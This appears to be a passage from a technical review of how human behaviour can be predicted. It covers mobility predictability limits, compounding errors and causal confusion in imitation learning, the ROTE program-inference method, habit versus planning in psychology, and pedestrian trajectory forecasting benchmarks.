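Song et al. (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, asked how well any method could predict a person's location from their earlier locations. They used three months of billing records for 50,000 mobile-phone users. The records gave the nearest tower whenever someone used the phone. A tower covers about three square kilometers on average, so a "location" is roughly a neighborhood. For a typical user, about 70 percent of the hours had no data. Song et al. dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps. For the rest, they estimated what complete records would have shown, using a method they had first checked on 100 people with hourly locations.

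For each user they estimated the entropy $S$, the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next hour's location given the earlier ones. If a typical user had moved at random among the places they visited, the entropy would have been about 6 bits, equivalent to 64 equally likely places. The actual figure was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to $2^{0.8} = 1.74$ places. A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a ceiling on accuracy, $\Pi$, which solves

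$$S = H(\Pi) + (1 - \Pi)\log_2(N - 1),$$

where $N$ is the number of places and $H(\Pi) = -\Pi \log_2 \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi)$. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the forecast is right, and the second is the most uncertainty that can remain about where the person is when it's wrong. With $S = 0.8$ and $N = 64$, the ceiling is 0.93. Most users were close to this value, and none was below 0.80. Much of the predictability came from the order of the visits. When Song et al. used only how often each person went to each place, the most common ceiling was about 0.3.

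Song et al. did not predict anyone's location, which they described as beyond their goals. A news story from their university, Northeastern, was nevertheless titled *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010), which presents the ceiling as a finding about behavior in general. The nearest thing to a forecast in the study was a simple rule that picks the place where the user most often is at that hour of the week. The rule was right about 70 percent of the time. It did best at night, at about 90 percent, and worst around lunchtime and in the early evening, when people were on the move.

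Other researchers have come close to the ceiling with real forecasts. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility* used Markov chains to predict the movements of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, where the estimated ceiling was 88 percent. The predictions were 87 percent accurate for trajectories with stable statistics and 95 percent accurate for those without. The higher figure can exceed the ceiling because the entropy calculation behind the ceiling assumes that a person's habits don't change over the record.

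High scores of this kind partly reflect an easy task. *From A to B* (2016), which used GPS traces from 604 people, notes that the ceilings above 90 percent come from predicting where someone will be in the next time bin. A forecaster who always guesses "same place as last hour" will be right repeatedly while someone sleeps at home for eight hours. Predicting where people go when they leave is harder. Using precise location data for more than 400 people, *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* found that key limits on accuracy were places visited only once and trips to new places, which do not appear in a record of past visits.

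The ceiling also applies only to forecasts based solely on past locations. A friend who knows about Thursday's dentist appointment can do better. The 93 percent figure shows that people's movements are repetitive enough for pattern-based prediction to work well most of the time, but it doesn't rule out a role for goals, since people may repeat themselves because they want the same things every day.

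### Small errors that grow

The hour-of-the-week rule makes one forecast at a time. To forecast a whole path, a step-by-step model has to treat its own predictions as if they had happened. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a walker's third step will land slightly in the road. It must then predict the next step of someone standing in the road, a situation its recordings hardly cover, so another error becomes more likely.

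Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step when the model has the true history. By step $t$, the chance that it has already made a mistake is at most $t\epsilon$. If it never recovers from the first one, the expected number of wrong steps over a horizon of $T$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2 \epsilon.$$

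Doubling the horizon can therefore quadruple the errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item and then has to continue from its own outputs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, their formula for this example gives:

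| Steps predicted | Expected mistakes, given the true history | Expected mistakes, continuing from its own outputs | Upper bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to an inability to get back on track after a mistake. A goal-based predictor can recover because it can plan a route to the station from any position, even one where nobody has ever stood. Its long forecasts go wrong when it has inferred the wrong destination.

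The quadratic rate is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that errors grow at most in proportion to the horizon if training uses the log loss, one policy serves for all time steps, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent the expert exactly. Human behavior fits the last two conditions poorly. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary, and experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that a model's inability to represent the expert may matter more than a shortage of data.

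Imitation errors can be even worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the physical system is stable. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that errors in imitation policies often grew, and that states where they clearly died out were uncommon.

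Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner runs its policy, an expert marks the right action in every situation the policy reached, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes, errors then grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. This works for a robot when an expert is available, but researchers forecasting pedestrian movement can't ask strangers what they would have done in each situation the model predicts. The model can instead predict several steps at once from real observations, which Lazzati and colleagues found reduces compounding error in robot control.

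### Mistaking a by-product for a cause

A pattern-based predictor can also learn a real regularity that fails when someone relies on it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from recordings showing the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings very well. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

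De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, this extra information lowered the network's prediction error on new recordings of expert play, but the network scored fewer points when it played. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving game GTA V. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on recordings than one that didn't (0.83 compared with 0.99). But when the networks drove, the one with the path drove about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4).

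*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the most common form of this the copycat problem. Drivers usually do what they did a moment ago, so a network can score well by repeating the last action. It fails when the action needs to change.

How much this matters depends on the forecast. Brake lights reliably show that the car in front is slowing down, and anyone predicting its next half-second should use them. In the GTA V experiment, the network given the car's recent path predicted the next action better. Relying on such cues becomes a problem when someone runs the model several seconds ahead, or uses it to predict what the driver would do if a child stepped out, because the brake light in that simulated future comes on only if the model has already predicted braking. A good score on recorded data does not reveal this problem.

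De Haan and colleagues train a network that can work from any subset of its inputs. They then let it act, or question the expert about selected situations, to find the subset that contains the real causes. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) compared ordinary imitation methods with versions adjusted for causal structure. When hidden conditions shifted, the ordinary methods all dropped to near-zero success, while the adjusted ones kept much more of their performance. Neither approach adds a variable for goals. Knowing which observations a person responds to is enough to correct this error, even if the reason for the response is unknown.

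### ROTE: people as short programs

A script is a routine that someone follows step by step without deliberating each time, like the crosswalk routine that Jha and colleagues describe. Their predictor, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), represents a person's behavior as a short computer program, which it tries to infer from a few observed actions.

A language model receives the observations and writes 30 Python programs that might have produced them. Each program $\lambda$ has an internal state, such as "moving right," and rules for choosing an action and changing the state. The programs are deterministic but people are not, so ROTE gives the action a program prescribes a probability of $1 - \epsilon$ and divides $\epsilon$ among the others. Bayes' rule then weights the programs by how well they fit the history $h$:

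$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda).$$

The prior $p(\lambda)$ comes from the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. ROTE replaces programs that fit very badly, keeps the $k$ most probable, and combines their predictions:

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_\lambda p(\lambda \mid h)\, p(a \mid o_t, \lambda).$$

This has the same form as a goal-based predictor's sum over goals, with programs in place of goals. To look further ahead, ROTE keeps running the programs without calling the language model again, so long forecasts take little compute.

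The weights can become lopsided quickly. Suppose there are six possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$. A correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights, then after 20 steps one with 18 correct predictions is $45^3$ (about 91,000) times as probable as one with 15. As with a list of goals, this confidence is misplaced if the right program isn't on the list.

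Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in two simulated worlds. Construction is a small grid with walls and colored blocks, where agents can move in four directions, stay still, or pick up and drop blocks. The agents followed ten hand-written scripts, which ranged from walking back and forth to carrying green blocks to a corner. Partnr is a household simulator in which agents driven by language models do chores such as clearing up toys. The task there was to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next.

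ROTE was compared with behavior cloning, a language model asked directly for the next action, and AutoToM (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an automated form of inverse planning that uses a language model to propose the agent's possible goals and beliefs. The table gives the share of correct predictions for each method that used a language model, with its best settings and the best of three models. The forecasts ran about ten steps ahead in Construction and one step ahead in Partnr.

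| Method | Scripted agents, Construction | People, Construction | Household agents, Partnr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% | 54% |
| Direct prompting | 34% | 18% | 33% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% | 5% |
| Uniform guessing | 17% | 17% | 5% |

Behavior cloning also did worse than ROTE in all three tests, although in Construction it had trained on 900 recordings of the same ten scripts. ROTE used a single recording, plus whatever its language model had learned in training about programs and grid worlds. ROTE's programs also carried over to a new grid better than the other methods, though they were less accurate there than in the original grid.

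The comparison with inverse planning is much weaker evidence. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests, and with two of the three language models it scored zero throughout. Random guessing would score higher than that, so these small models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, probably couldn't run the method properly. The result provides little evidence about inverse planners with a sound list of goals and a working planner, like those of Baker and colleagues.

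To produce the human data, ten people acted out their own interpretation of each script without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's play and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the players about as accurately as these 25 people did, even though they had first seen three extra examples of the same player's behavior. It beat them on repetitive routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down." People were much better at predicting players who were moving all the pink blocks to a corner or patrolling the grid clockwise. Their advantage with the blocks is what one would expect if they were inferring goals, but that explanation fits the patrol less well.

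The design favored ROTE because the players had been told to follow scripts. The experiment therefore could not show how much ordinary behavior is scripted. Jha and colleagues also found that forcing the programs into a rigid sequence of states hurt the forecasts in Partnr, and they suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

### Does the program contain a goal?

In one of Jha and colleagues' examples, a household robot picks up a toy. At that point, ROTE divides its weight between programs that tidy the bedroom and programs that put toys on chairs in the living room. Once the robot sets the toy on a chair, ROTE puts most of the weight on "bringing toys to chairs". Having toys on chairs sounds a lot like a goal, because someone could be trying to bring it about.

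A program that predicts how someone will carry a toy to a chair may or may not model a goal, depending on how it works out the route. If the program is a fixed list of moves (four left, two up, put down), it will predict that the toy ends up on the floor when the chair has been moved. A program that always steps closer to the nearest chair can reach a moved chair but may get stuck behind a wall. A program that searches for a path to the chair can also get around the wall. This last program contains a target and a planner, so a forecaster who uses it is making a goal-based prediction, whatever the method is called.

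ROTE allows all of these because Python can express them. Three of the ten Construction scripts used path search, so a program that reproduced one of them exactly would have had to plan. Goals can also enter in an optional first step, when the language model summarizes the behavior in plain words before writing any code. The sample summaries that Jha and colleagues published begin with the agent's "overall goal or strategy."

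Other programs include no goal. A sample program from Partnr explores if it can, picks something up if it can't explore, and puts something down if it can do neither, without checking what belongs where. A program like this could still score well because the test scored only the choice of tool, not the object or its destination.

Even the program with path search captures only part of what a person tidying a room wants. If the chairs were full, the person would probably use a shelf, while the program would have nowhere to put the toy. Predicting the switch to the shelf requires representing why the toys were going onto the chairs, and twenty steps of observation may not reveal that reason.

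## Plans, habits and how people predict each other

A forecaster can be right about what someone wants and still be wrong about what they will do, because people don't always work out how to get what they want. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that found the same in rats. The rats first learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then took the lever away, paired the food with illness, and later put the lever back. Rats with moderate training no longer pressed it, but rats with extensive training kept pressing.

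Someone who knew that the rats no longer wanted the food would have been right about the moderately trained rats and wrong about the extensively trained ones, while someone who had only a record of past lever presses would have been right only about the extensively trained rats.

Planning means choosing an action for its likely results, using knowledge of how the world works. A habit is a tendency to repeat a response in familiar circumstances, usually one that has worked before, without reconsidering the results. It can trigger a single action or start a whole script. Gershman and colleagues point out that habits can be rational, since they take little thought and lead to good results while the surroundings stay the same. They go wrong when a person knows about a change but has not yet experienced its effects.

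### The two-step task

Habit and planning usually lead to the same action, so ordinary behavior rarely shows which of them produced it. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) uses a gambling task in which they can lead to different choices. On each trial, the participant first chooses option A or B. Option A leads to one screen (say, a pink one) 70 percent of the time and to a blue screen 30 percent of the time. For option B, the percentages are reversed. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so participants have to keep learning, but the 70/30 rule never changes.

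Suppose a participant thinks that every option on the two screens pays out half the time. The participant chooses A and reaches the blue screen, which follows A only 30% of the time, then picks an option there and wins. The win raises the estimate for that option from 0.5 to 0.6. A participant who plans uses the 70/30 rule to value the first choices. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the participant switches to B. A participant acting from habit ignores the rule. Because choosing A ended in a win, A's value rises to 0.6 while B's stays at 0.5, and the participant leans toward A again.

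| What happened on the last trial | Habit favors | Planning favors |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same first choice | Same first choice |
| Usual screen, no win | Other choice | Other choice |
| Unusual screen, win | Same first choice | Other choice |
| Unusual screen, no win | Other choice | Same first choice |

Only the trials with an unusual screen distinguish the two. Daw and colleagues gave the task to 17 people, with 201 trials each. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the size of this effect depended on whether the screen had been the usual one, as planning predicts. To estimate the mixture, Daw and colleagues gave each first-stage option a combined value,

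$$Q(a) = w\, Q_{\text{plan}}(a) + (1-w)\, Q_{\text{habit}}(a),$$

and turned these values into probabilities with a version of the Boltzmann rule. The median $w$ was 0.39, so habit had somewhat more weight than planning, and the middle half of the participants ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. In the example above, with $\beta = 5$, a pure planner would choose A again with probability 0.45 and a purely habitual person with probability 0.62. For someone with the median mixture the probability is 0.56, so a forecast that assumed pure planning would lean the wrong way.

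Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region researchers link to habit learning, reflected planning as well as past rewards, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. The researchers had expected it to reflect only past rewards. The result makes it harder to think of habit and planning as two separate systems that compete for control.

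The 39 percent figure may not be a good guide to how people choose elsewhere. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* shows in simulations that planning does not improve performance on the original two-step task, so participants had little reason to make the effort. A more serious problem is that the figure may partly reflect confusion about the task. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that many participants misunderstand the rules, and that someone who always plans but has the rules wrong can look like someone who mixes planning and habit. When participants received more detailed instructions, their choices became mostly planned, with little or no sign of simple habit.

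For example, suppose a participant wrongly believes that A will lead to whichever screen it led to last time. After A leads to the blue screen and a win, they plan to get back to blue by choosing A again. After A leads to blue and no win, they plan to avoid blue by choosing B. These choices match the "habit" column, though they all come from planning. An experimenter could distinguish the two by explaining how the screens work, which would change the planner's choices at once but leave a habit in place. The walker who doesn't know the café is closed poses the same difficulty for inverse planning.

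### When past behavior predicts better than intention

Psychologists have compared the same two influences outside the laboratory by asking people what they have done and what they intend to do, then checking later what they did. Ouellette and Wood (1998) combined such studies in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*. They separated acts that people can perform daily or weekly in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt or attending class, from acts that come up once or twice a year in changing circumstances, such as voting or getting a flu shot. For each group, they estimated how much weight a forecaster who uses both past behavior and intention should give each. Their correlations also imply how much of the variation in later behavior each kind of information could explain.

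| Kind of act | Weight on past behavior | Weight on intention | Explained by past behavior alone | Explained by intention alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, stable setting | 0.45 | 0.27 | 41% | 35% | 45% |
| Rare, changing setting | 0.12 | 0.62 | 14% | 45% | 46% |

Past behavior alone predicts seat belt use and class attendance almost as well as past behavior and stated intentions together. But it predicts flu shots and voting poorly, and adding it to stated intentions hardly improves those forecasts.

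This comes close to directly comparing pattern-based and goal-based prediction, but most goal-based predictors have less information than a stated intention provides. The intention names the action itself, whereas a forecaster who knows only the goal has to work out the action. Past behavior also reflects more than habit. Among the frequent acts, it correlated at 0.70 with intention, so a forecaster who uses past behavior is also capturing much of what people intend.

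The estimates come from only 14 sets of results, which varied widely even within each group. Ouellette also tested the idea by asking 141 students about recycling and watching television. Past behavior seemed to matter more for students who did these things in a consistent setting, but the difference only approached statistical significance.

*Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) combined 267 studies that measured habit more directly, such as by how automatic an act feels. Habit and intention each predicted behavior when the analysis included both. Habit predicted behavior more strongly when the act was simple and people had many chances to repeat it, but intention did not become a correspondingly worse predictor of those acts. So it is fairly clear that records of past behavior become more useful as habits form, but less clear that intentions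 become less useful.

### The gap between intending and doing

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53, across 422 studies, between what people intend and what they later do. That is strong for psychology, but it overstates how much behavior changes when an intention changes. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experimental tests in which one group received a treatment that strengthened its intentions and another didn't. A medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behavior, about 0.36 of a standard deviation. A forecaster who hears that someone has just resolved to take up running should raise the probability of a run, but by less than the correlation suggests.

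Most of the gap between intention and behavior comes from people who intend to act and don't. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, 2015) cites a review of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 percent of the people who intended to act failed to, while only 7 percent of those who didn't intend to act acted anyway. A forecaster who knew these rates would have an average log penalty of 0.69 for people who intend to act, about the same as for a coin toss, and 0.25 for people who don't.

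Some of the failures are simple lapses. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent forgot when something else divided their attention. Other people miss a good opportunity, give in to a temptation or fall back on an old habit. These failures don't show that people's goals differed from the ones they reported. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the errors are in the planner $p$, and a goal-based predictor needs to include them there.

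Stable intentions predict behavior better than ones that fluctuate. Experience with an act at first makes intentions better predictors, because it makes them more stable. After a certain point, more experience makes them worse predictors, because the act becomes automatic and people do it whatever they currently intend.

### How much of daily life is habitual

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in Britain and Australia to report what they were doing at six moments a day for a week. The participants also rated whether habit had made them start the activity, whether habit helped them carry it out, and whether they had intended to do it. Habit had started 65 percent of the activities and helped people carry out 88 percent. People had intended 76 percent of all the activities.

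The University of Surrey's press release about the study, *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025), adds that 46 percent of the activities were both started by habit and intended. It follows that about 19 percent were habitual but not intended, 30 percent were intended but not started by habit, and 5 percent were neither. Most of the habitual activities were therefore also intended, although the headline contrasts habit with choice. A forecaster could often have predicted these activities from either the person's intentions or their routine.

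The figures come from people's own reports of their behavior, which may exaggerate the overlap. Ouellette and Wood suggest that people who often do something tend to conclude that they must have intended it. For example, someone asked about their third coffee of the morning might well say they had meant to have it.

### Infants, chimpanzees and learned rules

People have a lot of practice at forecasting each other, so their methods may offer evidence about what works. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others to explain or predict what they do. Some of the evidence that people do this comes from infants.

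Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers measure how long they look. An infant watches the same event repeatedly until it loses interest, then sees changed versions of the event. If it looks longer at one version than another, researchers infer that it found that version more surprising. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* describes an experiment in which 13-month-olds watched an actor play repeatedly with one object. They then looked longer when the actor reached for a different object than when the actor reached for the same object on a new side. Since reaching to a new side changes the movement but not the apparent goal, the infants seem to have been keeping track of the goal. When a different actor reached, they looked equally long in both cases, as if they took the goal to belong to the original actor.

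A learned rule would also explain these results. An infant who had only noticed that this person's hand goes to that toy would be surprised to see it go elsewhere, and would have no expectations about anyone else's hand.

Researchers have long disputed the same point about chimpanzees. Suppose a chimpanzee leaves a banana alone whenever a dominant rival is facing it. The chimpanzee may understand that the rival can see the banana, or it may have learned that rivals who face food tend to fight over it. A chimpanzee can only work out what a rival sees from observable cues, such as the direction of the rival's head, and a rule can link those cues directly to what the rival does next. So for any forecast that seems to require reading a mind, some rule about behavior gives the same forecast.

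Researchers devised the goggles test to get around this. The subject tries on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that look the same from the outside except for the color of their rims. It then watches someone else put on one of the pairs. The subject has never seen how anyone behaves while wearing them, so it can't have learned a rule from watching others. If it expects the wearer of the opaque pair to miss things, it is presumably drawing on its own experience of being unable to see. Like the roadworks at the street corner, the test creates a situation that the predictor's records of other people don't cover.

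A skeptic can still propose a rule that includes the subject itself, such as "anyone wearing the red rims fails to find things." Passing the test would therefore be evidence against rules learned by watching others, but it would not exclude every rule.

### Adults expect plans more often than habits

The standard account of adult theory of mind is that people assume others choose efficient plans for reaching their goals, given what they know. Baker and colleagues' inverse planning models express this assumption mathematically. Gershman and colleagues describe such models as extremely successful at predicting what people infer about others' beliefs, desires and plans.

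That success mostly concerns judgments about goals. In a typical study, participants watch a figure move through a maze and rate what it probably wants, and the researchers compare these ratings with the model's. A close match shows that observers reason as if the figure were planning. It doesn't show that real people would do what the observers expect, since the experimenter decides how the figure moves. In Jha and colleagues' study, by contrast, 25 observers had to predict the next moves of real players.

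Gershman and colleagues tested whether observers also allow for habit. In one experiment, 264 people saw a map on which someone took the shortest available route home from work, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. After two trips, 94 percent of the observers predicted that the person would take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86 percent did. Most observers had not used habit in their forecasts, but when the researchers revealed that the person had kept to the old route, many explained it by habit or routine (43 percent after two trips and 57 percent after eight).

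The observers in the map experiment probably overestimated how much commuters plan. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which most people who had followed a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later. When a commuter had made eight trips, the observers gave the old route a probability of only about 0.15. If real commuters missed half of all new shortcuts, that forecast would have an average log penalty of 1.03, worse than the 0.69 for guessing fifty-fifty. The two tasks differ, so this is only a rough estimate of how large the error might be.

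In two follow-up experiments, people answered questions about a man named Bob who had commuted for between 5 and 100 days before the shortcut opened. When the question mentioned habit, they thought Bob more likely to stick to his old route the longer he had used it, though their estimates leveled off at around one half. When the question didn't mention habit, the number of days made no clear difference.

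People expected habits much more readily in a story about a door. A man starting a new job learns that the knob on his office door will jam if he turns it counterclockwise. Observers predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). If the knobs in his home turned clockwise, the average answer was 83. If they turned counterclockwise, it was 41, so observers leaned slightly toward expecting him to turn the office knob the wrong way, even though he knew it would jam and had good reason to avoid that.

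The average also depended on the circumstances. It fell to 33 when the man's home knobs turned counterclockwise and he was rushing to a meeting, and rose to 64 when he had plenty of time and hesitated first. Observers also expected more mistakes if he was preoccupied with an upcoming talk with his boss. People do tend to rely on habit when rushed or distracted, so the observers had a reasonably good idea of when planning fails. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may associate habit with brief routine actions and planning with finding a route.

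People's everyday explanations can also make goals hard to distinguish from patterns. In *Theory of mind on demand*, participants described the mental states of people they knew and gave their reasons. One participant attributed a preference for blonde women to a best friend because "All his girlfriends were blonde". The evidence for this preference was the friend's past choices, so using it to predict his next girlfriend would give the same answer as extending the pattern.

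### When there are too many plans to consider

The amount of computation that inverse planning requires is a problem for human observers too. Suppose someone is collecting four parts to build an object, and each part is available in three places. Even if the order is fixed, they can collect the parts in $3^4 = 81$ ways, and the observer would have to consider another 81 for every other object the person might be building.

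Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, tested people on problems like this. A figure on a grid collected colored parts, and 47 adults who had seen part of its path rated four objects it might be making. A full inverse planner considers every plan $p$ for each goal $g$ when it judges the observed actions $\mathbf{a}$:

$$P(\mathbf{a} \mid g) \propto \sum_{p} P(\mathbf{a} \mid p)\, P(p \mid g).$$

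Nakahashi and Yamada's alternative replaces $P(\mathbf{a} \mid p)$ with $P(p \mid \mathbf{a})$, the probability an observer would assign to the plan after seeing the actions. This favors plans that are easy to predict from what the figure has done so far. It makes little sense as a description of how the figure chooses, because the plan now depends on the actions, but it may describe how people simplify the problem.

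The average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the simplified model and 0.77 with full inverse planning. Full inverse planning matched people less well when the figure had more kinds of part left to collect, but the simplified model did not. A few participants came closer to full inverse planning than to the simplified model. Nakahashi and Yamada chose problems on which the two models disagreed, so the results don't show how often people's shortcuts lead them to infer a different goal than full inverse planning would in ordinary life.

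People might instead approximate inverse planning with less computation. Chandra and colleagues think it implausible that people work out in advance what someone would do from every possible position, because people can quickly judge scenes they have never encountered. Their snapshot method plans only from the positions it needs, and its results matched people's judgments in three studies. If people do something similar, they could reason about goals even in fairly complex scenes without considering every plan.

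## Tests on pedestrians and drivers

Pedestrian forecasting is one of the easier areas in which to compare forecasters that use goals with those that don't, because it has a standard test. The test uses two sets of video recordings, ETH and UCY, of 1,950 people walking through five public places. The forecaster receives eight of a walker's positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. Researchers usually train on four of the places and test on the fifth, so a forecaster can't do well by memorizing where people walk in a particular place.

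### Measuring the error in a path

Two numbers summarize how far a predicted path $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_n$ lies from the true one. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the two over all the steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_n - p_n \rVert.$$

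If a forecast drifts 0.1 meters farther from the true path at every step, its final error after 12 steps is 1.2 meters and its average error is 0.65 meters. In published results, too, the final error is usually about twice the average.

Displacement error is a poor measure of whether a forecast makes sense. Suppose a walker reaches a fork and is equally likely to end up three meters to the left or three meters to the right. A forecaster who predicts "left" has a final error of zero half the time and six meters the other half, an average of three. A forecaster who predicts a path straight up the middle, where nobody walks, is also off by three meters. If training penalizes squared distance, as it often does, the middle path even scores better, with an average penalty of 9 against 18 for "left". Negative log-likelihood would reveal the mistake, but most new papers report displacement errors,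 according to *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving*.

Many researchers deal with forks by letting the forecaster submit 20 paths and scoring only the one closest to the actual path. This rewards a forecaster for covering both branches, but it also rewards one that spreads its guesses widely, and the score doesn't account for how probable each guess was. Best-of-20 errors are much lower than single-guess errors and can't be compared with them.

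### Planning toward a known destination

*Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* presented the earliest of these forecasters, which was meant to help robots reach their destinations without getting in people's way. The forecaster learned how strongly walkers avoid different features of their surroundings, then predicted their paths by planning efficient routes.

*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) applied maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to 92 videos of people walking to a car, away from a car or through the scene. A vision program labeled each part of the scene as grass, pavement, sidewalk, car and so on, and the method estimated how strongly each attracted or repelled walkers. In the learned model, for example, people tend to stay on the sidewalk even when cutting across the parking lot would be shorter.

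They compared this planner with three simpler forecasters. One chose the next step using only the features of the neighboring squares. Another used counts of which way people had gone from each square before. The third was a random walk.

| Forecaster | Average log penalty per step | Typical probability given to the actual step |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1.594 | 20% |
| Features of neighboring squares | 1.935 | 14% |
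| Counts of past moves | 2.152 | 12% |
| Random walk | 2.197 | 11% |

The planner clearly outperformed the pattern-based method, but it had a large advantage. Kitani and colleagues fixed the start and end of every path in advance, and only the planner could use the destination. The result shows that a map and a supplied destination improve a forecast, but not that inferring a destination is worthwhile. The pattern-based method also had so few recordings that most squares had hardly any past moves to count, so it did barely better than chance.

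In a separate test, the planner had to infer the destination as the person walked. For most activities, its forecasts came close to their best accuracy after about 30 percent of the path. The planner also worked in a scene it hadn't trained on. When tested on the first of two scenes, a planner trained on the second had an average error of 10.4 pixels, against 9.9 for one trained on the first. On the second scene, the planner trained on the first did better than the one trained on the second (7.5 pixels against 9.0), probably because the first scene had more recordings. A table of counts could not transfer between scenes because its rows refer to particular squares.

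Later planning models also accounted for how people respond to each other. *Forecasting Interactive Dynamics* (2017) uses game theory to model pedestrians who plan around each other, and reports a 25 percent improvement over an earlier activity-forecasting method.

### The constant-velocity result

By 2019 most research attention had moved to neural networks that learned from recorded paths and had elaborate components for representing a walker's history and neighbors. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these networks with a rule that needs no training. The rule predicts that the walker will repeat their last step 12 times.

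The rule had an average error of 0.39 meters on the standard test, compared with 0.44 for RED and 0.45 for SR-LSTM, two leading neural networks. The error at the last predicted position was 0.83 meters for the rule, 0.91 for RED and 0.94 for SR-LSTM.

Nearly all of the rule's lead over RED came from one of the five places, a street outside a hotel. On the other four, the rule's error averaged 0.42 meters and RED's averaged 0.43. Schöller and colleagues traced the networks' trouble at the hotel to the direction people walked. Most people there walked up and down the camera's view, while most people in the other four places walked across it. The networks had learned the usual direction of travel and applied it at the hotel, where it was wrong. A basic network had an error of 1.59 meters there. Giving it the walker's movements instead of positions reduced the error to 0.45, and also turning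 the training paths at random angles reduced it to 0.30. With both changes, RED's average over all five places was 0.41, almost the same as the rule's.

The researchers also tested whether the walker's earlier steps mattered. They retrained both networks on only the last movement instead of seven, and the errors did not rise (they went from 0.42 to 0.41 for the basic network and from 0.41 to 0.40 for RED). The last movement apparently contained almost all the information these networks could use from the walker's recorded path.

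The networks' errors rose to 0.47 and 0.45 when they also received the recent paths of the 12 nearest people. Even those people's true future positions, which no real forecaster could have, did not help. Either people rarely change course for each other in these recordings, or the networks could not learn how they do it.

None of these experiments tested whether modeling destinations improves prediction. The networks had no map and no variable for where someone was going, so the constant-velocity result is not evidence against goal-based prediction. Someone heading straight for a doorway across an open square keeps the same speed and direction, so an inverse planner would predict much the same path as the constant-velocity rule. The result still shows how little there is to gain over 4.8 seconds, because most people walk straight ahead for the roughly six meters they cover in that time, whatever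 their goals.

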